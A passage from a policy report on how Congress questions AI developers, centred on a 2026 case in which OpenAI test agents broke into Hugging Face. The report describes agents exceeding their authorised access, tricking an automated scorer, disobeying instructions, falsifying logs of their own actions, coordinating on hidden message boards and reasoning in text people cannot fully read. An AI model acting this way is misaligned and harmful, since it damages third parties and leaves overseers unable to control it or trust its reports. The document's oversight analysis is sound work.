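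The senators had also asked what percentage OpenAI was actually devoting to safety research, but only if it did not plan to keep its promise. OpenAI said it did plan to keep it, and so avoided giving the figure. The senators would have done better to ask for the figure either way.

Another question was whether OpenAI could stop critics from selling their shares in company-organised sales. The company replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the question.

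Even so, the reply gave later letter writers details to ask about. In it, OpenAI disclosed that it had set up an anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff concerns in March 2024. In their letter of 8 August, Warren and Trahan (2024) asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, what had happened to them, and whether anyone who used the line had been punished. They also asked for copies of the messages that Kwon had said were sent to staff about changes to their agreements. In 2026, Representative Greg Casar likewise followed up on a footnote in OpenAI's reply about Hugging Face.

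Grassley (2024) asked only three questions, with a deadline of 15 August, but one was the best in the three letters. He asked how many requests OpenAI had received since the start of 2023 from employees who wished to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had permitted each disclosure. The answers would have given him a refusal rate. The public response was much less specific and described OpenAI's policy rather than how it had handled requests. In the statement quoted in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), a spokesperson said that the policy protected employees' right to raise issues with government agencies.

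### Writing a question that is hard to evade

A precise question defines the event, sets a period and asks for a count along with the total it came from. It also requests the underlying document, asks the company to name a responsible person, and requires it to state what it does not know. Suppose that a member wants to ask:

> Have your models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and what are you doing to prevent it?

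A company could reply with one incident it has already published and two pages on its commitment to security. This version would be harder to answer that way:

> Between 1 January and 30 September 2026, how many times did a model that your company was training, testing or using, internally or publicly, connect to a computer system it was not authorised to reach? How many further attempts did your controls block? For each successful connection, give the date, the date an employee first noticed it, the owner of the system and the date you told the owner, and attach the internal incident report. State how many runs in the same period gave a model access to software tools, and for how many of those runs a person or monitoring software checked the logs. Name the executive responsible for these answers. List any models, systems or dates for which your records are incomplete.

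The first sentence covers unreleased models and avoids words like "escape" and "incident", which a company might define narrowly. The dates show how long the company took to notice each connection and to tell the system's owner.

The total number of runs matters because ten unauthorised connections in a thousand runs would be far more worrying than ten in ten million. The number of runs that someone checked matters just as much, since a company that reads few of its logs will find few problems. But runs differ greatly in length, and developers may count them differently. Staff should use a briefing to find out what each company records before choosing a unit of measurement.

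Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for "a detailed accounting of all instances where OpenAI's products previously bypassed safety protocols". The subject is a good one, but OpenAI could answer that a manager had approved an exception, so no protocol was bypassed. A request for every release in which the company shortened, postponed or waived a planned test would leave less room for argument. Their request for a flowchart of the review process was stronger because they wanted it to show who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto.

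Members can also write directly to the people responsible. In June, Foushee and Thompson (2026) sent a letter about chatbots, shootings and suicides to Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, and Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility. A chief executive can plausibly claim not to have known about a particular test, but the head of the testing team would find that harder.

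Members most often leave out the request to state what is unknown. The five senators came close in 2024, when they asked how large a risk must become before OpenAI's monitoring would be "highly likely" to catch it. A proper answer requires a company to admit that it would miss something smaller. Two years later, OpenAI disclosed that it had taken about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

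A written promise gives a later committee something to check, but it is poor evidence of what the company is doing now. At least seven of the senators' 12 questions concerned OpenAI's plans or commitments. Lawler and Gottheimer (2026) likewise asked AI companies to "commit, in writing" not to down-rank official campaign and congressional websites in answers to political queries.

### The letters of 2025 and 2026

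Companies had more reason to comply with Jim Jordan's requests of March 2025 than with the 2024 letters, because as chair of House Judiciary he could issue subpoenas. But his requests were about censorship, so Congress would have learned little about whether the models were safe, even from complete replies. Any documents would also have gone into the committee's files, where other members might never see them.

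In December 2025, senators including Schatz and Katie Britt wrote to eight AI companies about their safety disclosures. Jobin (2025) quotes their argument that this information helps outside evaluators assess a model's risks. When reporters asked for comment, Anthropic and Meta pointed to their transparency websites and Microsoft declined to comment. Legislators should anticipate this response when they write letters, and can ask each company to cite the exact page that answers each question or to say that no public document does.

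In the most relevant request before the new Congress, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in September 2026. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, the representatives asked for a complete inventory of attempts by the companies' models to gain outside access, and details of the safeguards against further breaches, by 2 October. They cited an OpenAI agent that had reached confidential data in an Australian government health portal in June, and unauthorised access to the websites of several US agencies. They wrote that these acts would be serious cybercrimes if a person had committed them.

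Their request improved on the earlier letters by asking for an inventory, a request that is much harder to answer with a description of company policy, and by going to five companies, which allows members to compare the replies. But a comparison could make an honest company look worse, because the company with the best monitoring might report the most incidents. The totals requested in the rewritten question above would help members tell a careful company from a reckless one.

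By early December, none of the five appears to have published a reply. They may have answered privately, but private answers would not help outsiders judge how complete the published incidents are. Lieu and Foushee were already among ten representatives from both parties who told House leaders in September that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Gottheimer has since moved towards compulsion on a related question. On 17 November, he called for mandatory government reviews of powerful models before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

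### Why companies answer selectively

Companies have some decent reasons for withholding information. When the reason is security, a committee can ask for an answer in two parts. For example, senators requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex in a letter to the administration about access to AI models (U.S. Senate, 2026). A developer could similarly provide a confidential annex, although the committee would first have to agree on who could read it.

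Lawsuits are a more awkward problem, because anything OpenAI or Anthropic tells Congress could end up in court. The state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law, and the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed both companies. Their lawyers will therefore resist calling an event a "failure" or a "breach", but they have less reason to withhold dates and original logs that an investigating agency can demand anyway.

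A company can often protect a trade secret by giving less detail instead of refusing to answer. The exact size of its next training run would interest a competitor, but a range might be enough for a committee. Some companies may claim that the material is too sensitive for Congress. Secrecy News' *Congressional Oversight Manual, and More from CRS* quotes a 2011 manual that describes this as a common tactic, along with claiming that a law or rule forbids disclosure. If a company says a law forbids disclosure, staff should ask which law and which part of it.

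The fear of leaks is reasonable too. Eight days after Kwon signed his reply to the senators, Warren and Trahan were citing a copy on the Washington Post's website. A company that expects publication will probably write something that reads like a press release. *Investigations Toolkit* also warns that mistakes in an early account may themselves become the focus of the investigation. Committees can make early answers safer by asking what the company knows as of a given date and inviting corrections two weeks later.

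Legislators have good reason to make cooperation easy, because it can be much faster than compulsion. OpenAI answered the senators in nine days, whereas Backpage took 14 months to hand over most of its documents. Cooperation can also be more candid. In an informal briefing, an engineer might admit that nobody understands why a model behaved as it did, which a lawyer would probably remove from a written answer. However, OpenAI's quick reply in 2024 was of limited use, because much of it described the company's own policies.

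Once the new House committees have organised in January, a Democratic chair could resend the September questions as a committee request, with a short deadline and a subpoena ready for any company that does not reply. A company that had already compiled a full inventory would only need to update it.

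## A worked case: what Congress asked about the Hugging Face breach and what it received

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. Roughly 700 agents took part over several days, and OpenAI did not realise its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Members of both parties then wrote to OpenAI. The fullest exchange was with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who asked about the break-in, earlier incidents and whether the company had followed its own rules. OpenAI answered the questions about the break-in reasonably well but answered the others much less well.

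### The letters and their deadlines

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it suspects an AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the models also got into accounts on other services |
| 31 July | Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chair and ranking member of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity, request a briefing |
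| 10 August | Casar, Doris Matsui and 27 other House Democrats send 23 questions, due on 24 August, and ask OpenAI to publish the logs |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an outside review |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to Casar |
| 2 September | Casar lists nine unanswered matters and sets a new deadline of 15 September |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley sends 16 questions, due on 1 October, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sends seven, due on 24 September |

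The request for a briefing from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) had the strongest backing, because the subcommittee's leaders from both parties signed it, but it listed no questions and set no date. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the briefing. Ramirez signed Casar's letter ten days later, so she evidently still wanted answers, and Mother Jones reported in September that OpenAI had delayed conversations with House members about the breach.

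The letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) was not backed by a subpoena because all 29 signatories belonged to the minority. It gave OpenAI two weeks to answer 23 questions, which had 33 lettered parts in total. The signatories did not say which answers they needed most, so OpenAI could choose which to prioritize.

Neither letter included a preservation request, although the State Attorneys General had sent one on 4 August. Even that request came too late for some of the evidence because, according to OpenAI's technical report, its staff wiped and rebuilt compromised machines soon after they discovered the problem in July. They were right to clean up quickly, and they saved some of the agents' files, but a committee that wants the original machines examined would have to ask within hours.

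OpenAI missed Casar's first deadline by a week, and it is unclear what, if anything, it sent by the three later deadlines. Casar wrote on 2 September that OpenAI had failed to release the logs, and no later release is known. Mother Jones reported that the company had provided some of them on 31 August, but Casar had read OpenAI's reply when he wrote that, and The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not send the logs.

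### How far OpenAI answered the 23 questions

In its reply, OpenAI largely referred members to material that was already public: its presentation at the Black Hat security conference, a blog post, the METR and Redwood review, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. The table below relies on the follow-up letter from Casar (2026), press reports, and documents that OpenAI and its reviewers published, rather than the reply itself. Some answers may therefore have been fuller than the table suggests.

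| Result | Subject of the question, with its number | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, fully or nearly so (5) | Timeline of the breach (1); the models involved (2); their other internal uses (3); when OpenAI learned that models could get out of test environments (10); their safety training and tools (14) | What became of the data and credentials the agents took; the name of the main model |
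| Partly answered (11) | When OpenAI could have stopped the breach (5); preventing another (7); monitoring (8); whether OpenAI knew the model could move between servers (9); the agents' objective and instructions (12); material left for later models (15); newly discovered software flaws (16); accounts on other services (17); the pause in training (19); links to forthcoming models (20); rules for reporting incidents (21) | Among other things, the exact prompt, reported cases of disconnected monitoring, and any contact with government |
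| Not answered (4) | How often models got unauthorised internet access (4); the models' classification under OpenAI's safety framework (11); how often internally deployed models exceeded their limits in the past year (13); other incidents affecting companies, and whether OpenAI had found them all (18) | The counts, the classification and any assurance that the list was complete |
| Unclear (3) | Earlier warnings (6); safeguards for models that can act alone for long periods (22); what OpenAI still did not know (23) | Casar did not mention these in his follow-up |

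Casar's nine complaints to OpenAI each concern a different question. In four cases OpenAI had left out the main thing he asked for, and in the other five it had left out part of what he asked for. On the same day, he told Anthropic that it had not fully answered similar questions about earlier warnings and remaining unknowns. He made neither complaint to OpenAI, which suggests that it had said something about both topics.

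OpenAI was most forthcoming about dates. According to its technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems.

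Congress can use this, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing something embarrassing. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Casar says OpenAI let its tests continue after both the June and July alerts. This seems slightly unfair about July, when the company appears to have paused them for a day or two.

OpenAI does not explain who decided against stopping the test in June, whether those people knew about the May sighting, or who approved the restart. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* argues that these are now the useful questions. Casar could not have asked them on 10 August, because OpenAI did not publish the dates until 26 August. In his follow-up, he mentions the dates but does not ask who made the decisions.

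### The questions that failed

The requests for counts failed most clearly. Casar asked how often the models had reached the internet without authorisation, how often any internally deployed model had exceeded its limits in the past year, and how many other incidents had affected outside companies. OpenAI's reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote. Its technical report describes several of these, but Casar never got a total.

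The letter from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". A total would have helped members judge that remark.

Casar had also asked whether OpenAI believed it had identified every unauthorised action, and on what basis. Within ten days of OpenAI's reply, outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal says the agents had used the site to communicate for weeks. If the researchers are right about who made the posts, OpenAI's published account was substantially incomplete. The researchers also suggest that the company knew about the site by June, in which case it left out an episode it already knew about.

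The wording of the questions gave OpenAI some excuse. Question 13 asks how many times a model took "an action outside its authorized boundary", and the Hugging Face breach could be counted as one incident, as 700 agents or as many thousands of actions. But OpenAI could have chosen a unit and explained its choice. It may also not have known the answer, since a company that missed a large attack for a week has probably missed smaller ones, but then it should have told Casar that it didn't know.

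OpenAI's silence about what it told the government is harder to excuse. Casar asked whether the company had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any agency, and OpenAI named none in its reply. A yes or no would have revealed no trade secrets, although OpenAI's lawyers may have been cautious because state attorneys general were already asking about the breach. Members can get some of this information by asking the agencies what they received.

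Question 11 concerned the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. Casar asked at what level OpenAI had classified the models, when and by whom, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. The members also said in the letter that OpenAI had released a model in February that it rated as high-risk for cybersecurity, but without certain safeguards the framework prescribed. OpenAI justified this by saying that the model could not act on its own for long periods.

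If OpenAI had classified the models involved in the breach, it could have answered in a few lines. Perhaps nobody had classified the main one, a research prototype that the company never meant to release. This is only a guess, but it would be important for Congress to find out, because if it is right, a model could attack another company before anyone had applied the framework to it.

Casar asked OpenAI to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" that nothing similar happened again, which no company could honestly promise. In the same question, he reasonably asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that could recursively improve itself before it had such guardrails. OpenAI ignored both parts.

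OpenAI's answers closely follow what it had already chosen to publish, and the 29 members seem to have received little that they could not have found in the public reports. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had previously described its engineers' work on automated shutdown capabilities, which reporters had picked out as apparently new in the reply.

### What the outside reviewers could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by METR and Redwood Research, is the main independent account based on OpenAI's own records. Both organisations are non-profits that study risks from AI systems. OpenAI first offered the three reviewers two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the reasoning text, and about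 1.2 million message board entries. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The reviewers took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free use of its model for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

With this access, the reviewers found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. Congress could hardly have discovered this by letter. Casar and his colleagues, following the companies' early statements, had written that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but the agents already had a way to produce them. The reviewers also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

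The review had considerable limits, however. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the final week, which is why Casar refers to an 18-day window and Blumenthal to a single week of data. The reviewers did not examine the message boards that agents had used since May, or the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, but not the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its response to the incident, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

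Congress has only OpenAI's own account of what its staff noticed and decided before 20 July. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

The reviewers also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. Hawley objected to this in his letter, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that its own researchers could not use the model either, and it had shut the model down in July, so the lack of access may not have been obstruction. Without access, nobody outside the company could test how the model would behave in other circumstances.

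Wijk and his co-authors acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board in the main week. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. The falsifications the reviewers found were small and obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler ones. The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to analyse it. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

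OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the review. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text. One noted redaction, made to protect OpenAI's intellectual property, covers how the company trained and used the main model. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the model. "Many" may be too strong, but the hardest thing for Congress to find out is how a company uses an unreleased model.

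Casar dismissed the exercise as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". OpenAI did choose the investigators and set the limits, but it also gave them more data when they asked, and their published findings were unflattering. The better criticism is that six days was too short. According to The Decoder, METR itself has said that a full investigation, covering the causes in training and whether the planned fixes would work, could take weeks or months.

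### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI has said little in public about why it withheld the rest. When Hawley wrote in September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This implies that OpenAI thinks the report should be enough.

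The 37-page report contains no code snippets and omits the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's own account is a few pages shorter but includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. The report also omits the prompt, and OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about it. The reviewers say the agents were clearly told to use only one specified software flaw, but they do not reproduce the instructions. If they are right, the agents disobeyed an explicit rule, and the text of the prompt would let others confirm it.

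OpenAI partly explains why the report leaves out its staff's decisions. It says the report focuses on technical lessons, while a separate review of how the company responds to such incidents continues. Members could reasonably ask when that review will finish and whether they will see it.

There were good reasons not to publish the logs in full. They probably contain working credentials, instructions for exploiting software and private data belonging to Hugging Face. Many individual transcripts run to millions of words or word fragments. But OpenAI did show unredacted transcripts to three outsiders. Casar made his request easy to refuse by asking for public release. A committee could instead ask for its staff, or experts it chose, to read the logs under supervision. It would still need to pay for the expertise and computing power to make sense of them.

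If a committee asked for OpenAI's internal investigation, the company could claim attorney-client privilege over some of its outside experts' findings. OpenAI says it retained those experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Hugging Face has its own records of what the agents did on its systems, and a committee could ask for those without going through OpenAI.

### Anthropic's reply to a similar letter

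On 10 August, Casar, Matsui and 20 colleagues also wrote to Anthropic, whose models had hacked outside companies in three incidents during testing. *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) lists many of the same subjects, including earlier warnings, the models' objectives and the steps to prevent a repeat.

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day its answers were due. It said that the earliest incident had occurred in April, and that it had begun reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. That incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months, considerably longer than the Hugging Face breach had. Anthropic also described how its Mythos 5 model had recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and had then convinced itself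 that it was in a simulation.

In his follow-up to Anthropic, Casar (2026) said that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. Anthropic did not say how often its internally deployed models had exceeded their limits in the past year, or whether it had told any government body. It also withheld the logs and gave an incomplete answer about the prompts and the models' reasoning. Its rival OpenAI left similar gaps, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the questions and partly in what any developer is willing to volunteer.

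Anthropic supplied one useful figure that OpenAI had not, the total number of test runs it had reviewed (141,006). Members can compare the three incidents with that total. But Casar had to ask which models, dates and kinds of test the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now rule out other incidents. Until Anthropic answers, nobody outside the company can calculate a meaningful incident rate.

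Because Casar wrote to both companies, he could use OpenAI's actions to press Anthropic for more. He cited OpenAI's technical report when he asked Anthropic to publish one of comparable depth, and OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest training run when he asked whether Anthropic would do the same. Anthropic had already agreed to an independent review by METR. But he called both replies "insufficient" and ended his complaints with the same sentence, though Anthropic had met the deadline and OpenAI had missed it by a week. A company deciding how much effort to put into its next reply might conclude that meeting the deadline makes no difference.

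### The letters of 9 September

Hawley was better placed than Casar to get answers because he chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he opened a formal investigation and wanted a wide range of documents as well as answers. Kapko (2026) adds in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that the request covered internal communications and the reasons for leaders' decisions. These records are the most likely to show why the tests continued after the June alert.

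Hawley also asked for every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI had not given Casar a one-year count, so it seems unlikely to have produced one covering more than ten years.

Blumenthal, a Democrat then in the minority, sent only seven questions, but several were well chosen. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, a narrow question on which the reviewers could contradict a false answer. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, learned of the breaches, and which of the committee's recommendations, if any, the company had rejected. OpenAI could answer both from minutes and emails that should already exist.

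The force of both senators' deadlines has changed since September. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and his successor will have to decide whether to continue the investigation. Blumenthal will be in the majority, and a chair may be willing to back his questions with a subpoena.

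## Hearings: what they draw out and what they miss

OpenAI did not explain in its letters who let its hacking test continue after the June alert. Members could ask at a hearing, where a witness answering aloud, on camera and perhaps under oath would find it harder to refer them to a blog post. But the AI hearings held since 2023 have brought out few facts that companies had not already published. They have done more to put executives' positions on the record and draw public attention.

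### How a hearing runs

The chair chooses the subject, the date and most of the witnesses. Under House and Senate rules, a committee normally announces a hearing at least a week ahead, and the minority can insist on a day for its own witnesses. In practice, the two sides usually agree informally that the minority will pick one witness on a panel of about four.

Witnesses almost always testify by invitation. A committee can subpoena someone who refuses, subject to its own rules, but its staff first negotiate with the company's lawyers over who will appear and when. The company may offer a policy director instead of its chief executive, and a committee chair who wants a hearing soon has good reason to accept.

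The chair and the ranking member open with statements, and the chair's usually gives the purpose of the hearing. In a House Homeland Security Committee transcript from December 2023, for example, the subcommittee chair says the subcommittee will hear from experts on the uses of AI in cybersecurity and on the security of AI itself. A clear statement of purpose also helps the committee if a witness later disputes that a question is pertinent.

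Each witness submits written testimony, often only a day or two before the hearing, and then summarises it in about five minutes. Committees usually publish the full text, which is often more useful than the spoken summary because it is longer and staff can check it against a system card or an earlier statement. The chair may put witnesses under oath, although lying to a committee can be a crime even without an oath.

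Members then question the witnesses. House rules give each member five minutes per witness panel in the first round, including the witnesses' answers, and the parties take turns. Senate committees set their own limits, usually five to seven minutes.

After a hearing, members can send written questions for the record, which the committee publishes with the answers. These can cover far more than the hearing did. When Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg appeared before two Senate committees in April 2018, 44 senators had five minutes each. In June the company sent more than 450 pages of answers to about 2,000 written questions. Many of the answers repeated one another, and most of the media attention had faded by then.

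Questions for the record are the right way to ask a frontier developer for documents, and for counts and dates that no witness could be expected to remember. A chair can make a proper answer more likely by announcing a deadline at the hearing and getting the witness to accept it aloud.

### Twenty members and four witnesses

Suppose 20 members each have five minutes to question a panel of four witnesses. That gives 100 minutes of questioning, or 25 minutes per witness. A member who wants to hear from all four has 75 seconds for each. If members talk for half of their time, each witness spends about 12 and a half minutes answering.

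Opening statements from the chair, the ranking member and the four witnesses would add 30 minutes, for a total of 130. The House Homeland Security Committee's June 2026 hearing, *The AI Security Landscape*, had a three-hour slot. With 20 members, a slot of that length would leave 50 minutes for second turns, enough for half of the members, if nobody had to leave for a vote.

Members usually concentrate on the best-known company. If its witness got half of the questioning, that would be only 50 minutes, of which perhaps 25 would be answers. Representative Greg Casar's August letter to OpenAI had 33 lettered parts. If all 20 members spent the entire 100 minutes on them, each part would get about three minutes.

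The rotation makes this worse. A witness who spends 90 seconds describing the company's commitment to safety has used nearly a third of a member's turn, and the next member belongs to the other party and may want to pursue a different subject. Members can plan a sequence of questions together, with one asking when staff first saw the agents misbehaving and the next asking who decided to carry on. But each of them would have to give up a chance to ask about something else.

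A better option under House rules is for a committee to let selected members or its staff question a witness for longer than five minutes, up to an hour in total, divided equally between the parties. With 30 unbroken minutes, a staff lawyer could follow one decision from the first alert to the restart of the test.

### How members use their time

Some members use hearings mainly to send a political message, a practice called grandstanding, rather than to get information. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park measured grandstanding in 12,820 transcripts of House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. She used human ratings of a sample of statements to train a model that scored all the members' statements.

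Park found more grandstanding among members with little power over legislation, including minority members when one party held both Congress and the White House, and members of powerful committees who were not chairs. It was also more common in committees on foreign affairs and national security, where the president has most of the power.

These findings fit the position of House Democrats in 2026 rather well. They may grandstand less once they hold the committee chairs, but President Trump's veto will still limit what they can pass, and members of both parties increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. Park scored what members said, not what witnesses disclosed, so her results don't measure how much information Congress loses. She later found that grandstanding tended to increase a House member's share of the vote at the next election, so a member who spends five minutes establishing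 one date may be giving up votes.

The choice of witnesses matters at least as much. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Ban, Park and You compiled data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that the amount of analytical information witnesses supply varies by type of witness, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. Their data end before the hearings on frontier AI, and there seems to be no comparable study of those.

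The mix of witnesses can vary widely between AI hearings. All four witnesses at the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 came from technology companies, while none of the five at a Senate hearing on "rogue" AI in September 2026 worked for a frontier developer. A House panel in June 2026 was more mixed, with witnesses from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (a body set up by AI companies) and a security firm, along with a policy analyst (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

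### What the AI hearings produced

The table lists the main hearings and the legislative steps that followed. None of those steps appears to have become law by early December 2026, and some might have happened without a hearing.

| Date | Session | Main speakers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, the researcher Gary Marcus | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences for advanced models |
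| September to December 2023 | Nine closed Senate forums | More than 150 executives, researchers and advocates | Four senators published a policy "roadmap" in May 2024 |
| 17 September 2024 | The same Judiciary subcommittee | Former insiders from OpenAI, Google and Meta | Senator Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025 |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave | Senator Cruz introduced a bill to let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules |
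| 17 December 2025 | Two House Homeland Security subcommittees | Witnesses from Anthropic, Google and security companies | No bill clearly linked to the hearing |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management | Two AI evaluators, a former OpenAI researcher, a law professor and a security executive | Hawley promoted a bill on liability for AI agents |

At the 2023 Judiciary hearing, Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. He added that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Both answers would be useful to anyone drafting a reporting law, but OpenAI had already published the month in which GPT-4 finished training, and Altman had told an audience in April that GPT-5 was not in training. The hearing put his answers on the congressional record but did not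 require OpenAI to tell the senators if its plans changed.

Altman also recommended independent audits and a new agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, he told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The two positions may be compatible, since his licences would have applied only above a certain level of capability. Still, senators can now cite both statements and ask him what changed.

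The Commerce hearing focused on American competitiveness and revealed little about the safety of American models. The most newsworthy disclosure came from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said the company barred its employees from using the Chinese app DeepSeek because of concerns about data security and propaganda.

The closed forums gave senators more time with the executives than hearings did, but less chance to press them. More than 60 senators attended the first, on 13 September 2023, but they could not directly question the guests, who included Altman, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The executives may have been more candid than they would have been in public, but there is no transcript to check. The later roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year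 for non-military AI innovation and left most questions about regulation to the committees.

The 2024 hearing was probably the most informative of the early ones because its witnesses had left the companies and could describe problems the companies had not volunteered, such as weak internal security at OpenAI.

The House Homeland Security hearing of December 2025 followed Anthropic's disclosure that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The committee had asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the company sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The substitution arguably helped members who wanted technical answers. Much of what the public knew about the campaign still came from Anthropic's report a month earlier.

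Google's written testimony for the same hearing described an automated system that constantly attacks its Gemini model to find weaknesses (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). An obvious follow-up question would be how often those attacks still succeed. Axios (2025) judged that members of both parties saw the danger AI posed to cybersecurity but did not know what to do about it.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing and the missing executives

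On 10 August 2026, Rep. Greg Casar and 18 colleagues asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule public hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) quotes their demand that the executives "answer questions under oath" about recent break-ins by AI models. They also wanted independent experts to testify.

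Johnson seemed unlikely to agree. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reports that he had met Altman in June, called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" approach to regulation. According to MeriTalk, Johnson saw AI executives again on 29 September, at the closed-door White House meeting where they signed the voluntary accord. By early December, no House committee appears to have held the hearing Casar requested.

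Senator Josh Hawley held his subcommittee's hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", the next day. He said he had invited Altman, who declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). No subpoena is known to have followed.

The five witnesses were Chris Painter, president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown; and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos. Painter was there because METR had helped to review the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during the test, so the roughly 700 that took part in the break-in were about 7 per cent of them.

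Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was only partly in English and that people could not fully understand. They had no reliable way to monitor such a system. If such reasoning becomes common, a committee could obtain every log from an incident and still not know why the model acted as it did.

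Painter wanted the government and the companies to share more with the public about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work, and incidents in which agents behave in unwanted ways (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). In his written testimony, he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Several senators supported more public reporting, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026).
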